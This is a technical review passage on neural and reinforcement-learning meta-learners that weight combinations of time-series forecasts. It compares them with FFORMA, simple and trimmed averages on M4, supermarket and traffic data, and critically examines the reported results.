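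To make the search for good weights more efficient, Fu and colleagues first trained the actor to identify the best model, using a cross-entropy loss, and then had it try many weights that put nearly everything on one model. They found that reinforcement learning tended to overfit by always choosing the model that did best on the training set. To reduce this, they stored cases with low rewards separately and trained on them alongside the ordinary ones. The table shows sMAPE on the four test datasets. The gating network is a supervised alternative that outputs weights for the same trained base models.

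| Data | Simple average | Best single model | FFORMA | Gating network | RLMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 79.83 | 73.69 | 80.77 | 74.06 | 72.11 |
| Air temperature | 26.44 | 25.80 | 25.78 | 25.66 | 25.50 |
| Electricity load | 3.51 | 2.75 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| M4 daily | 3.93 | 2.39 | 2.72 | 2.45 | 2.31 |

Fu and colleagues write that RLMC was best on all four, but FFORMA and the gating network both did better on electricity load. The gating network differs from RLMC in more than its training method, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. A fairer test would train RLMC's actor directly on the error of the combined forecast.

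Medeiros and Pinto (2025), in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts*, use a simpler form of reinforcement learning that has no neural network and selects a method instead of learning weights. Their procedure keeps a table that describes each past situation by the candidate methods' accumulated squared errors and records how well each method did next. It uses the method that did best after the most similar past situation, or the simple average if no past situation is similar enough.

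With the M4 competition's 61 sets of forecasts as candidates, this procedure had a mean squared error of 15.2 on the 414 hourly series, compared with 16.1 for the best single entrant. The comparison is not quite fair because the entrants forecast all 48 test hours in advance, while the procedure learns from the outcomes of earlier test hours. It has to do so because the candidate forecasts cover only those 48 hours.

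The procedure had a lower error than the simple average on 12 of 14 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the gains were all below 1%.

### Training on simulated series with known weights

Real series come with outcomes, but nobody knows what the right weights were. Montero-Manso and Scharth get around this by simulating series from a known mixture. Each simulated series is

$$y_t=w\,y_t^{\text{ETS}}+(1-w)\,y_t^{\text{ARIMA}},$$

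where the first component follows an exponential smoothing model, the second follows an ARIMA model, and $w$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The same random shocks drive both components, because in practice people fit both methods to the same series.

Neural-Puzzle is a network trained on these series to minimize squared error. It produces the forecast directly from the history, so no base forecaster has to run on a new series. On M4's yearly data it had a MASE of 3.01, compared with 3.09 for a network trained only on exponential smoothing series and 3.08 for one trained only on ARIMA series.

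Montero-Manso and Scharth also compared Neural-Puzzle with the simple average of those two networks. Neural-Puzzle was more accurate on 50.7% of M4's yearly series, 50.3% of its quarterly series, and between 48.2% and 59.1% of the series in each of four smaller datasets. They say this supports the usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle, that the gains from unequal weights are often small compared with the difficulty of estimating the weights.

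The test covers only two kinds of model, and these overlap. For example, simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as one type of ARIMA model, so different values of $w$ can produce nearly identical series. The known $w$ also describes how the series was generated, and the best weights for two fitted methods may differ from it. If a short history makes the estimates of ARIMA's parameters very imprecise, the best weight on ARIMA's forecast may be small even when most of the series came from an ARIMA model.

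## What does the network read, and how is it built?

The losses in the previous section work with any network that outputs one score per base forecaster. Designs differ mostly in their input. Some networks take series features that a person chose in advance, while others take the raw series and learn their own features during training.

### Hand-made features or learned ones

Hand-made features turn a history of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length. In FFORMA, a series with 13 observations and one with 835 both become 42 numbers. Most of these have a meaning a forecaster can check. Because they already summarize the series, a small network can learn from them.

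Somebody has to choose the features, though, and the network can't use a property of the series that they don't measure. Ma and Fildes add that calculating the features takes a lot of work. Some, such as smoothing parameters, require fitting a model to every series. Li, Kang and Li (2019), in *Forecasting with time series imaging*, object that the usual features describe a series as a whole and miss local patterns, such as signs of heart failure in a medical signal. A trend strength of 0.8, for example, doesn't show whether the trend stopped a year ago.

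A network that learns its own features adjusts them to reduce the forecasting error, whereas the formula for trend strength stays the same whatever the pool contains. But such a network has more parameters, so it needs more training series, and its features are hard to interpret. In practice it also needs inputs of equal length.

The input can also include how well each forecaster has done so far. *FARE* (2026), a system for daily retail sales, combines forecasts based on their past errors, how much the current forecasts disagree and features of the series. Past errors on one product are noisy, so the system first shrinks them towards a global mean.

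### A small network on hand-made features

Ma and Fildes built a network of this kind to compare with their main design. Its 39 inputs are 27 features of a product's weekly sales, six of the same features calculated on price reductions, and those six again calculated on displays and advertising.

Each of the 128 units in the first layer multiplies the 39 inputs by its own parameters, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The next layer turns the 128 results into 64 numbers in the same way, and a third layer turns those into 32. During training, dropout sets a random 80% of the 32 numbers to zero at each update, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. The output layer turns the 32 numbers into nine scores, and softmax turns the scores into combination weights.

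This network has about 15,800 parameters. Ma and Fildes tried versions with two and four hidden layers, found that accuracy hardly changed, and chose three arbitrarily. *Breaking Silos* (2025) uses an even smaller design, a single linear layer from features to scores.

### The two-channel convolutional network

The main design of Ma and Fildes is a convolutional network that takes the raw series as input. It slides filters, which are short lists of parameters, along the series. At each position, it multiplies the observations under the filter by these parameters and adds up the results.

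For example, a filter with the parameters −1 and 1 turns monthly sales of 100, 103, 108 and 104 into the monthly changes, 3, 5 and −4. ReLU replaces the −4 with zero, and the average of the three results is about 2.7. This number measures how strongly the series tends to rise from month to month, so it is a feature much like the hand-made ones, except that training chooses the filter's parameters.

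The network has two channels, which are separate stacks of filters. One takes 48 weeks of sales. The other takes several series, including prices, displays, advertising and calendar events. These series also cover the seven weeks to be forecast, because a retailer knows its promotions in advance. This could help the network choose between forecasting methods. Earlier retail studies found that simple methods do well in weeks without promotions, but methods that use promotion data do much better in weeks with them.

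Each channel has three convolution blocks, with 64, 128 and 64 filters. Every block applies its filters and then ReLU, and the filters of the later blocks run over the outputs of the block before. Ma and Fildes don't give the filter widths, but Felici and Sudoso, who reused the design, set them to 2, 4 and 8. If the filters move one step at a time, a channel with a single input series has these dimensions:

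| Block | Filters | Width | Observations behind each output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 2 | 192 |
| 2 | 128 | 4 | 5 | 32,896 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 12 | 65,600 |

That is about 99,000 parameters, more than six times as many as in the network on hand-made features.

The first two blocks end with a squeeze-and-excite step, which adjusts how much each filter counts for each series. The "squeeze" averages each filter's output over time, and the "excite" passes these averages through two small layers that produce a number between 0 and 1 for every filter. The network then multiplies each filter's output by its number. If a filter that detects sudden jumps gets 0.1 for a smooth series, its output has little effect on the later layers.

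After the third block, global average pooling replaces each filter's output with its average over time, leaving 64 numbers per channel. The network joins the two channels' outputs into 128 numbers, applies dropout at the same 80% rate, and passes the result to a softmax layer that outputs the nine weights.

Averaging over time keeps the network small, but it discards almost all information about when something happened. A change in the trend last month matters much more for the forecast than one ten years ago, yet both add about the same amount to the average. Many hand-made features have the same weakness, but Collopy and Armstrong's hand-written rules could compare the recent trend with the long-run one.

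The loss of timing may also make the promotion channel less useful. A promotion planned for next week affects the average almost the same way as one from last spring, so the channel mostly measures how often a product is promoted. Ma and Fildes found that the channel added very little accuracy. Their own explanation is that the sales series already reflects most of the effect of prices and promotions.

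The filters also cover a short stretch of time. Comparing one December with the next takes 13 consecutive months of data, so an output that depends on only 12 can't include that comparison. The network can still recognize a seasonal pattern from its shape within a year, but it can't directly measure how closely one year repeats the last.

### Series of unequal length

Ma and Fildes did not have to handle varying lengths because every series in their data covers 48 weeks. Felici and Sudoso used M4, where yearly series have between 13 and 835 observations and monthly ones between 42 and 2,794. They trained one network per frequency, with a fixed input length of 32 for yearly data, 64 for quarterly and 128 for monthly. These are the median lengths, rounded to the nearest power of two. They cut the oldest observations from longer series and padded shorter ones with zeros. The base forecasters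 still used the complete history, so for the longest monthly series the network computed the weights from less than 5% of the observations they used.

They also rescaled every series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one network can handle sales of 20 and of 20,000. If the zeros are added after this step, they look like a long period in which the series stayed exactly at its average. During training, the shortest yearly series have only seven observations left, so 25 of the 32 inputs are zeros, and global average pooling includes all of them. In the online phase, the same series have 13 observations and 19 zeros, so their learned features can change just because there are fewer zeros. Hand-made features don't need zeros, although a trend strength calculated from seven observations is not very reliable either.

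### Turning the series into a picture

Li and colleagues used networks that were built to recognize objects in photographs. They first turn each series into an image called a recurrence plot. For a series with 120 observations, the plot is a grid of 120 by 120 cells, and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ records how far apart the values at times $i$ and $j$ are:

$$R(i,j)=\min\big(|x_i-x_j|,\ \epsilon\big).$$

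They rescale the series to run from 0 to 1 and cap differences at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The values 100, 110 and 130 become 0, 0.33 and 1. The first two differ by 0.33, the last two by 0.67, and the first and last by 1, so the plot records 0.33, 0.5 and 0.5. A seasonal series produces diagonal stripes because values one cycle apart are similar. In a series with a steady trend, the differences grow with distance from the diagonal.

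The plot leaves out the sign of the differences, so a system that reads only the plot can't tell a steadily rising series from a steadily falling one.

Li and colleagues extracted features from the plots in two ways. The older one, SIFT, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each with 128 numbers. They compared these descriptions with 200 typical ones and summarized the matches for the whole image, its four quarters and its 16 sixteenths, which gives 21 × 200 = 4,200 features. The other way uses networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept all the layers except the last fixed and obtained 1,000 to 2,048 features, depending on the network.

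These features go into XGBoost, which is trained with FFORMA's loss and outputs the scores for softmax. XGBoost's trees therefore produce the weights, although Felici and Sudoso list the system's meta-learner as a deep neural network. Training on the forecasting error doesn't change the image network's fixed layers, so most of the feature extraction is still tuned to photographs.

A network already trained on photographs needs only a small collection of series, because most of its training is done. Li and colleagues argue that this approach works because the plots contain shapes and angles like those of real objects. They also show that the features separate yearly, quarterly, monthly, daily and hourly series. This is weak evidence that the features help choose a forecaster, because these groups differ in obvious ways, such as their length and seasonal cycle.

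### Replacing FFORMA's features

van Zyl (2023), in *Late Meta-learning Fusion Using Representation Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, kept FFORMA's loss but replaced both the 42 features and the trees with a network called DeFORMA. Its core is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. van Zyl changed its filters to run along a series instead of across an image. At the end, the network takes each filter's maximum over time instead of its average, and one more layer turns these features into weights.

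Image networks repeatedly halve the size of their input. Five halvings reduce a series of 32 observations to a single value, so van Zyl made the number of halvings a setting and tried one to five. Van Zyl padded shorter series with zeros here too.

Two extra sets of filters process the series before it enters ResNet-18. The differencing filters are one observation longer than the seasonal cycle (13 observations for monthly data), and their parameters must sum to zero. One possible filter has −1 at the start, 1 at the end and zeros between, which gives the change from the same month a year earlier. The moving-average filters are one cycle long, and their parameters must sum to one. With 12 equal parameters, a filter gives the average of the past year, which removes the seasonal pattern. Training chooses the parameters within these limits.

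Removing either set of filters made the forecasts clearly worse in all of van Zyl's experiments, so DeFORMA's learned features still depend on a person knowing the length of the seasonal cycle and building it into the network. Using a different image network or adding artificially altered training series did not help. The number of learned features also affected accuracy, but the maximum input length made little difference.

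van Zyl had expected learned features to do worse than hand-made ones on small datasets, but DeFORMA did well even on M4's 359 weekly series.

### A second branch for diversity

Felici and Sudoso wanted the network to avoid spreading weight over methods that make the same mistakes, so the second branch described earlier estimates whether each method belongs in the combination. This branch has its own copy of the three convolution blocks.

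The labels for the second branch come from the quadratic programme given earlier, which minimizes a function with squared terms under linear constraints. It divides a total weight of 1 among the methods, giving more weight to accuracy and to dissimilar errors. Suppose methods A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6. The correlation between the errors of A and B is 0.9, and between C's errors and those of each other method it is 0.2.

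The balance $\alpha$ between accuracy and dissimilarity differs for each series. It equals $\bar{q}/(\bar{q}+\bar{c})$, where $\bar{q}$ is the average of the entries in the correlation matrix and $\bar{c}$ is the average accuracy. Here it is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.72) = 0.46. The solution gives A 0.52, B 0.09 and C 0.39. With a threshold of 1/3, A and C get the label 1. B gets 0, although it is more accurate than C, because it is so similar to A that it adds little.

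The formula for $\alpha$ works only if the accuracies are positive. Felici and Sudoso define them as minus the series-level OWA, so they are always negative. With an average correlation of 0.6 and an average accuracy of −1, $\alpha$ would be −1.5, and the programme would favour inaccurate methods. Their code presumably rescales the accuracies first, since they say $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

With a threshold of 0.5, only A would keep its label in this example, and Felici and Sudoso warn that a high threshold can reduce the labels to a single best method. Because the shares sum to one, a threshold of $1/M$ always leaves at least one method with a label. The threshold for monthly data is 1.5 times that, so a series on which all nine methods get similar shares has no labelled method.

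They use labels instead of the shares themselves because the shares can change a lot when the forecast errors change slightly. Labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. A and B differ in accuracy by only 0.05, but if they swapped accuracies, B would get the label instead of A.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1.8 and 1, and the second branch outputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, by which the network multiplies them before softmax:

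| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from the scores alone | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Score after multiplication | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Final weight | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

B loses more than half of its weight, and the other two gain. As shown earlier, this only works as intended for positive scores.

Felici and Sudoso also tried a simpler design with one branch and no labels. It adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the combination weights and $\mathbf{Q}$ holds the correlations between the methods' errors. In the example, splitting the weight equally between A and B gives $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{w} = 0.95$, while splitting it equally between A and C gives 0.60. The penalty acts directly on the weights and requires no threshold.

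### What can be learned from a trained network

The combination weights are the easiest part to interpret. Ma and Fildes plotted the weights that their convolutional network gave each method on the test data. Gradient boosting had the largest average weight. Exponential smoothing got more than 10%, although it was the least accurate method on average, and it was most often the best. A plot of ten randomly chosen series shows how the weights differ between products.

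We can't tell from the weights why the network produced them. Ma and Fildes also examined their network's filters. Some in the first block were easy to explain, but after three blocks the features were too complex to interpret. Ma and Fildes found no obvious relation between the learned features and the hand-made ones.

Felici and Sudoso used Grad-CAM heat maps to find out which parts of a series affect the second branch. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each filter in the last block affects the output for one method, multiplies the filter's output at every time step by that strength, and adds up the results across filters. A time step with a high total contributed a lot to the choice of that method. The maps for different methods often highlight different parts of the same series, though some parts matter for several methods.

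These maps cover only four example series per frequency. Felici and Sudoso point out that the maps explain the choice of methods in the second branch, not the final weights. The maps are also blurry, because each output of the last block depends on about 12 observations. A stronger test would be to change the highlighted observations and check whether the chosen methods change too.

Felici and Sudoso also checked whether the two branches learn the same thing. They compared the 64 features from each branch using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, got values between 0.28 and 0.35, and concluded that the branches pick up different aspects of the series. However, two networks trained on the same task from different random starting points can also learn different features, and Felici and Sudoso don't report how similar two such networks would be.

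### What it costs

Training the network once takes up to six minutes. On a laptop, Felici and Sudoso solved the quadratic programme in about 2 milliseconds per series, or under two minutes for all 48,000 monthly series. Producing the labels and choosing the threshold and the loss setting $\lambda$ took about three hours for the monthly data. Most of that was probably repeated training, since there were 30 combinations of settings.

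Fitting the base forecasters takes far longer. Talagala, Li and Kang measured 666 seconds per 100 monthly series for a similar pool. At that speed, one pass over the monthly data would take about 89 hours if the series were processed one at a time. The procedure needs two passes, one on the shortened histories for training and one on the full histories for the real forecasts.

Ma and Fildes use a rolling window, which multiplies the number of models they have to fit. Their training and test sets together hold about 120,000 examples, and five of their nine methods fit a separate model to each one, so they needed at least 600,000 fits. The methods that learn from all products together need far fewer.

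Most methods fit each series independently, so researchers can spread the fitting over many processors. Making the network smaller or faster saves almost no time. Dropping one slow method from the pool, such as the automatic ARIMA search, can cut the total time by more than half.

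## Do neural weights beat averaging, selection and tree-based weights?

Networks that output combination weights usually beat both the simple average and selecting one method. Their advantage over FFORMA's boosted trees is much smaller, about 1% in most tests, and sometimes the trees do better. The advantage over averaging ranges from about 2% to more than 50%, mostly because the tests combine different pools of forecasts. A simple average is less accurate when some of the forecasts in the pool are bad.

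### Supermarket sales

Ma and Fildes tested their networks on 36,194 series of weekly store sales. Five of the nine base forecasters learned from one product at a time, and four from all products together. The error measure compares each method with gradient boosting, the base forecaster with the best average rank on the test data:

$$\text{relative error}=\left(\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\text{MAE}_n}{\text{MAE}^{\text{GB}}_n}\right)^{1/N}$$

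Here $\text{MAE}_n$ is a method's mean absolute error on series $n$ over the seven test weeks, and $\text{MAE}^{\text{GB}}_n$ is the same error for gradient boosting. This is a geometric mean, so a halved error on one series and a doubled error on another cancel out. (The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 would be 1.25.) A value below 1 means the method did better than gradient boosting.

| Method | Relative error | Average rank |
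|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, sales and promotions | 0.968 | 6.67 |
| Convolutional network, sales only | 0.970 | 6.71 |
| Network on hand-made features | 0.970 | 6.72 |
| FFORMA, sales and promotion features | 0.974 | 6.76 |
| FFORMA, sales features only | 0.977 | 6.86 |
| Weights calculated from past accuracy | 0.978 | 6.97 |
| Network that predicts each method's error | 0.979 | 6.99 |
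| Simple average | 0.986 | 7.12 |
| Average of the four most accurate methods | 0.996 | 7.11 |
| Gradient boosting alone | 1.000 | 7.17 |
| Network that picks one method | 1.050 | 7.73 |

The best network's errors were 3.2% smaller than those of gradient boosting and 1.8% smaller than those of the simple average. Random forest was slightly harder to beat than gradient boosting on this error measure, scoring 0.837 relative to exponential smoothing, compared with 0.847. The network's advantage over random forest is therefore about 2%, and the simple average is about as accurate as random forest.

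Weights can be calculated without a meta-learner by applying softmax to each method's past accuracy on the training data. These weights achieved almost half of the network's gain over the simple average.

Ma and Fildes also ranked 13 methods on every series, from 1 (most accurate) to 13 (least accurate). If all 13 were equally good, each would average 7, so the best network's 6.67 is a small lead, and it often loses on individual series. They then applied the Nemenyi test, under which a gap between two average ranks must exceed 0.096 here to count as larger than luck would produce.

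The three best networks did not differ significantly from each other. Ma and Fildes write that all three were significantly better than every other method, but the ranks don't support this for FFORMA with promotion features, which is only 0.04 to 0.09 behind them. The networks were significantly better than the simple average and FFORMA without promotion features. Even these results are less certain than they look, because the test treats the 36,194 series as independent, although many are for the same product in different shops during the same weeks.

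The best network was 5.0% better than gradient boosting in weeks with promotions and 1.6% better in other weeks. Much of the gap between those two gains comes from combining forecasts at all, since the simple average gained 2.6% in promotion weeks and nothing in other weeks. Similarly, the network's largest gain in any product category was 5.3%, for milk, where the simple average already gained 4.2%. For laundry detergent, the simple average was slightly worse than gradient boosting, but the network was 3.6% better.

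The choice of pool mattered more than the choice of meta-learner. Ma and Fildes's convolutional network had a relative error of 0.995 when its pool contained only methods fitted to single products, and 0.982 when it contained only methods fitted to all products. A simple average of a mixed pool, with both types of method, had an error of 0.986, which was better than the first result and close to the second. Moving from the better single-type pool to the mixed pool reduced the network's error by 1.4%, while replacing FFORMA with the network reduced error by 0.6%.

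The average of the four most accurate methods did so badly for a similar reason. The four were two versions of gradient boosting and two of random forest, and the two versions of each method differ only in how many past weeks they use. Their errors are nearly the same, so averaging cancelled little of the error.

### M4 and road traffic

Felici and Sudoso tested their two-branch network on the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series and on 17,200 series from Californian traffic sensors. They used the same nine base forecasters as FFORMA. Their comparison includes the version of FFORMA from *Forecast with Forecasts* (Kang, Cao and colleagues, 2020), which uses differences between the base forecasts as input. The table gives OWA.

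| Method | M4 yearly | M4 quarterly | M4 monthly | Traffic, daily | Traffic, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 1.267 | 0.975 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.483 |
| FFORMA reading forecast differences | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.851 | 0.803 | 0.478 |
| Plain network, one branch | 0.801 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.422 |
| Plain network with diversity penalty | 0.799 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.421 |
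| Two branches, no diversity labels | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.414 |
| Two branches with diversity labels | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.771 | 0.411 |

The full network has the lowest OWA in every column, and on M4 it beats FFORMA by 0.005 to 0.014. The plain network learns its features from the raw series and minimizes the error of the combined forecast. On M4, it is slightly worse than FFORMA on yearly and monthly data and slightly better on quarterly data.

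Some of the other scores that Felici and Sudoso report can't be right. For yearly data, they give an average sMAPE of 0.112 for the full network and 0.135 for FFORMA, a ratio of 0.83. The MASE values are 3.025 and 3.085, a ratio of 0.98. OWA divides sMAPE and MASE by fixed numbers and averages the results, so the ratio between the two OWAs must lie between 0.83 and 0.98. The reported OWAs are 0.794 and 0.799, a ratio of 0.994. The scores in the other four columns fail the same check.

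For M4, the OWA values are safer to use. FFORMA's 0.799, 0.847 and 0.858 match the scores of the original competition entry, listed on the page of *fforma-1*, a Python version of FFORMA. Of the three measures, OWA also shows the smallest advantage for the full network. There are no outside scores to check the traffic results against. The full network leads on every measure there too, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

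The last three rows of the table show which parts of the design helped. Adding the second branch without its labels improved OWA by 0.001 to 0.009 on M4 and by 0.019 and 0.008 on traffic. Felici and Sudoso attribute this gain to information from the second branch. But without the labels, that branch gets information about diversity only from the forecasting loss, so the gain may come from having a larger network that can multiply two sets of features.

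Training the second branch on the labels improved OWA by another 0.006 or 0.007 on M4 and by 0.002 or 0.003 on traffic. Another random starting point might change differences this small, and Felici and Sudoso give one score per design, without the spread over repeated training runs.

In their rank tests, the full network does significantly better than all the other meta-learners at every frequency, while FFORMA and its diversity version do not differ significantly. The tests use OWA calculated separately for each series, which favours the networks more than the official OWA does. On yearly data, the average series-level OWA is 0.996 for FFORMA, 0.896 for the plain network and 0.874 for the full one, although the plain network's official OWA is worse than FFORMA's. This is probably because the training loss is also a ratio for each series, so the network learns to do well even on series where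 every method's error is small.

### Weighting against picking one method

In the supermarket test, the network that picked one method per product had errors about 8% larger than the network that weighted the methods. It was the only meta-learner that did worse than gradient boosting alone. It also had a bias of 3.9%, although every method it could pick had a bias of about 2% or less.

The penalty for selection can be much smaller. Cawood and van Zyl trained FFORMA's trees on M4 and then, for each series, used only the method with the largest weight. Over the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, this gave an OWA of 0.798, compared with 0.788 for the weighted combination. Weighting was better at all six frequencies, by at most 0.015. Selection also beat the simple average of the same pool, which had an OWA of 0.847.

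The methods in the pool performed differently in the two studies. Cawood and van Zyl's pool included ES-RNN, the winner of M4, which combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent network (one that processes a series step by step). ES-RNN had the lowest average error at most frequencies, so a meta-learner that often picked it did well. In the supermarket data, exponential smoothing was the best method most often but the least accurate on average, so a network trained to predict the best method learns to pick a risky one.

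Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, calculated how well combining and selecting methods could do with perfect hindsight. Once the true values of an M4 series are known, a linear program can find the convex weights with the smallest absolute error. For FFORMA's nine methods, the best weights gave an average MASE of 0.944, and the best single method for each series gave 1.053. FFORMA itself had a MASE of 1.551. For 34% of series, the best weights put all the weight on a single method.

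Ankile and Krange conclude that FFORMA could in theory cut its MASE by 39% by weighting and by 32% by selecting. No meta-learner could get close to these limits, because most of the gap is due to chance. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and have independent, normally distributed errors. Picking whichever turns out to be closer to the true value reduces the average absolute error by 41%, but no rule for picking one in advance would help. Weights can fit chance even more closely, because a yearly series has only six test values and nine methods give eight free weights.

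For the same reason, adding methods never raises the hindsight error, even if the new methods are useless. When Ankile and Krange extended the pool from nine methods to 14, the hindsight MASE on their validation data fell from 1.077 to 0.883. Two of the additions were regressions for the 1st and 99th percentiles, which are deliberately extreme forecasts that widen the range a convex combination can reach. A step-by-step search also found four methods that together had a lower hindsight error than FFORMA's nine. This is better evidence about the pool, since it suggests that several of the nine are nearly redundant.

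### A fairer baseline than the average of everything

The accuracy of a simple average depends on the methods in its pool. The table compares three simple averages on M4 and includes FFORMA with its nine methods. The second row is Comb, the competition's benchmark, and the third is the average of the five methods that Cawood and van Zyl used: ARIMA, Comb, damped exponential smoothing, theta and ES-RNN.

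| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of FFORMA's nine methods | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.911 |
| Average of three kinds of exponential smoothing | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.920 |
| Average of the five methods | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| FFORMA's learned weights on nine methods | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 |

On yearly data, FFORMA is 16% better than the average of its own pool, 8% better than the average of three textbook methods, and less than 1% better than an average of five good methods. The last comparison is unfair to FFORMA because the five include the competition winner, which nobody could have identified in advance. Still, it shows that equal weights on a strong pool can nearly match learned weights on a weaker one.

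For yearly series, the seasonal cycle is one year, so the seasonal naive method gives the same forecasts as the naive method. Equal weighting therefore gives one flat forecast 22% of the total weight in the pool. Many yearly series in business and economics grow steadily, and a flat forecast falls further behind them with every year of the horizon. Much of a meta-learner's gain on yearly series may come from giving this forecast less weight.

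In another test on M4, Kang and colleagues used eight of the nine methods and report that their learned weights had a MASE 18.7% lower than the simple average. Almost a third of that gain comes from the 4,227 daily series, which make up 4% of the data. On these, the simple average had a MASE of 5.89 and the learned weights 3.23. Because the weights are convex, the MASEs of the eight methods must average at least 5.89. At least one method was therefore far worse than the learned combination, and the simple average gave it a weight of one eighth on every series.

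A trimmed mean limits this damage without any training. For each date, it drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. If nine methods forecast 100, 108, 110, 111, 112, 113, 115, 118 and 190, the simple average is 119.7 and the trimmed mean is 112.4. The method that forecast 190 gets no weight here but may get full weight on the next series, so a trimmed mean's weights change from series to series, as a meta-learner's do.

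In *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) tested this idea on FFORMA's pool. They removed methods that were inaccurate or whose errors were highly correlated with those of others. The trimmed mean of the rest was almost as accurate as FFORMA. It also had a lower risk of a bad forecast than either FFORMA or the simple average, as did the trimmed mean of all nine methods.

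Kourentzes (2018) also found that averaging a chosen subset of methods did better than selecting one or combining all of them. Accuracy can't be the only criterion for choosing the subset. In the supermarket test, the average of the four most accurate methods did worse than the average of all nine because the four were so similar.

Felici and Sudoso, Cawood and van Zyl, and Ankile and Krange all compare their networks with a simple average on M4, but none includes a trimmed mean of a screened pool. Another useful baseline would be a single set of weights, learned from the whole meta-training set and applied to every series. The closest baseline in these studies is the set of weights calculated from past accuracy in the supermarket test. Measured against those weights, the network's gain falls from 1.8% to 1.0%.

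Learned weights can also fail to beat a simple average when there is little training data. Kang and colleagues forecast the monthly sales of 955 products from a North American food manufacturer. They trained on those same series, using at most 27 months of history to forecast the next 12. FFORMA had a MASE of 0.960, and the simple average had 0.956.

### Networks against trees

Most of the gains above come from replacing equal weights with learned ones, so the next table shows the effect of switching from trees to a network separately. The third column uses the simplest network in each study, and the fourth uses the best one. A minus sign means the network did worse than FFORMA.

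| Test | FFORMA's gain over the simple average | Simplest network's gain over FFORMA | Best network's gain over FFORMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket sales | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| M4 yearly | 15.8% | −0.3% | 0.6% |
| M4 quarterly | 7.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| M4 monthly | 5.8% | −0.5% | 1.4% |
| Traffic, daily | 36.5% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| Traffic, hourly | 50.5% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| M4, pool of five with ES-RNN | 7.0% | −1.6% | (only one network) |

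The last row shows Cawood and van Zyl's comparison of FFORMA with FFORMA-N, a deep network that uses the same kind of features. FFORMA's trees had an OWA of 0.788 over the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, compared with 0.801 for the network, and they also did better on the hourly series. The network did slightly better on the weekly series (0.718 against 0.725) and the daily series (0.979 against 0.983).

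Their third approach, stacking, uses a network that reads the five forecasts and some features and outputs the combined forecast directly instead of weights. It had the best OWA on daily data, 0.927, where the five methods were similarly accurate and no weighting scheme did much better than the simple average (0.985). Stacking isn't confined to the range of the base forecasts, so it can correct an error that all five share, which may be why it did well here. But on the 414 hourly series its OWA was 1.427, compared with 0.847 for the simple average and 0.415 for FFORMA. The unrestricted networks described earlier were similarly unreliable.

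Cawood and van Zyl's scores aren't comparable with those of the M4 competition's entrants. The two researchers took the forecasts entrants had submitted for the test period, trained their meta-learners on the true test values of nine tenths of the series, and scored them on the remaining tenth. In a real forecast, nobody knows how the other series will turn out over the same period. Comparing their meta-learners with each other is fairer, since all of them had this advantage.

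Each of these studies changes more than the type of model when it replaces trees with a network. In the supermarket test, the network on hand-made features and FFORMA had the same inputs and the same pool, but only the network minimized the error of the combined forecast. FFORMA-N trains on labels for the best method, a worse target than the trees had. Felici and Sudoso's plain network differs from FFORMA in its inputs, its loss and its type of model. None of the studies trained trees to minimize the error of the combined forecast, so it isn't clear how much of any gain comes from using a network.

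The studies also differed in which method they tuned more carefully. Ma and Fildes chose their networks' settings on held-out supermarket data but gave FFORMA the settings that its developers had found for M4. Cawood and van Zyl tuned the trees with an automatic search of 300 trials and used a simpler procedure for the networks. In both studies the more carefully tuned method came out ahead, by about as much as better settings could plausibly improve it.

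Small changes in software can affect the OWA by about as much as the full network's lead over FFORMA on M4, which is between 0.005 and 0.014. With the original features, *fforma-1* gets OWAs of 0.802, 0.849 and 0.860 on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which are 0.002 or 0.003 worse than the original. With its own version of the features, it gets 0.818, 0.857 and 0.877, so reprogramming the features raised the OWA by between 0.008 and 0.017.

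Changing the trees' inputs can also help as much as replacing the trees. For each pair of methods, Kang and colleagues add up the squared differences between the two forecasts over the horizon, then divide by the total for all pairs. In the running example, with forecasts of 100, 110 and 130, the squared differences are 100 for A and B, 400 for B and C and 900 for A and C, so the inputs are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64. Kang and colleagues apply this calculation to the upper and lower ends of the methods' prediction intervals, which gives 56 inputs for eight methods.

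These inputs don't require choosing features and can be calculated even for a very short series. They omit how much the methods disagree overall, because forecasts of 100, 101 and 103 give the same three numbers. This does little harm, since the weights hardly matter when the forecasts are close together.

In their own test, the version that reads forecast differences had a MASE of 1.548 on M4, compared with 1.559 for FFORMA with the same pool and loss, but their average ranks did not differ significantly. On the 955 food products, it had a MASE of 0.937, which beat both FFORMA and the simple average. In Felici and Sudoso's table, trees that use forecast differences, which also avoid hand-made features, did better than the plain network on all three M4 frequencies.

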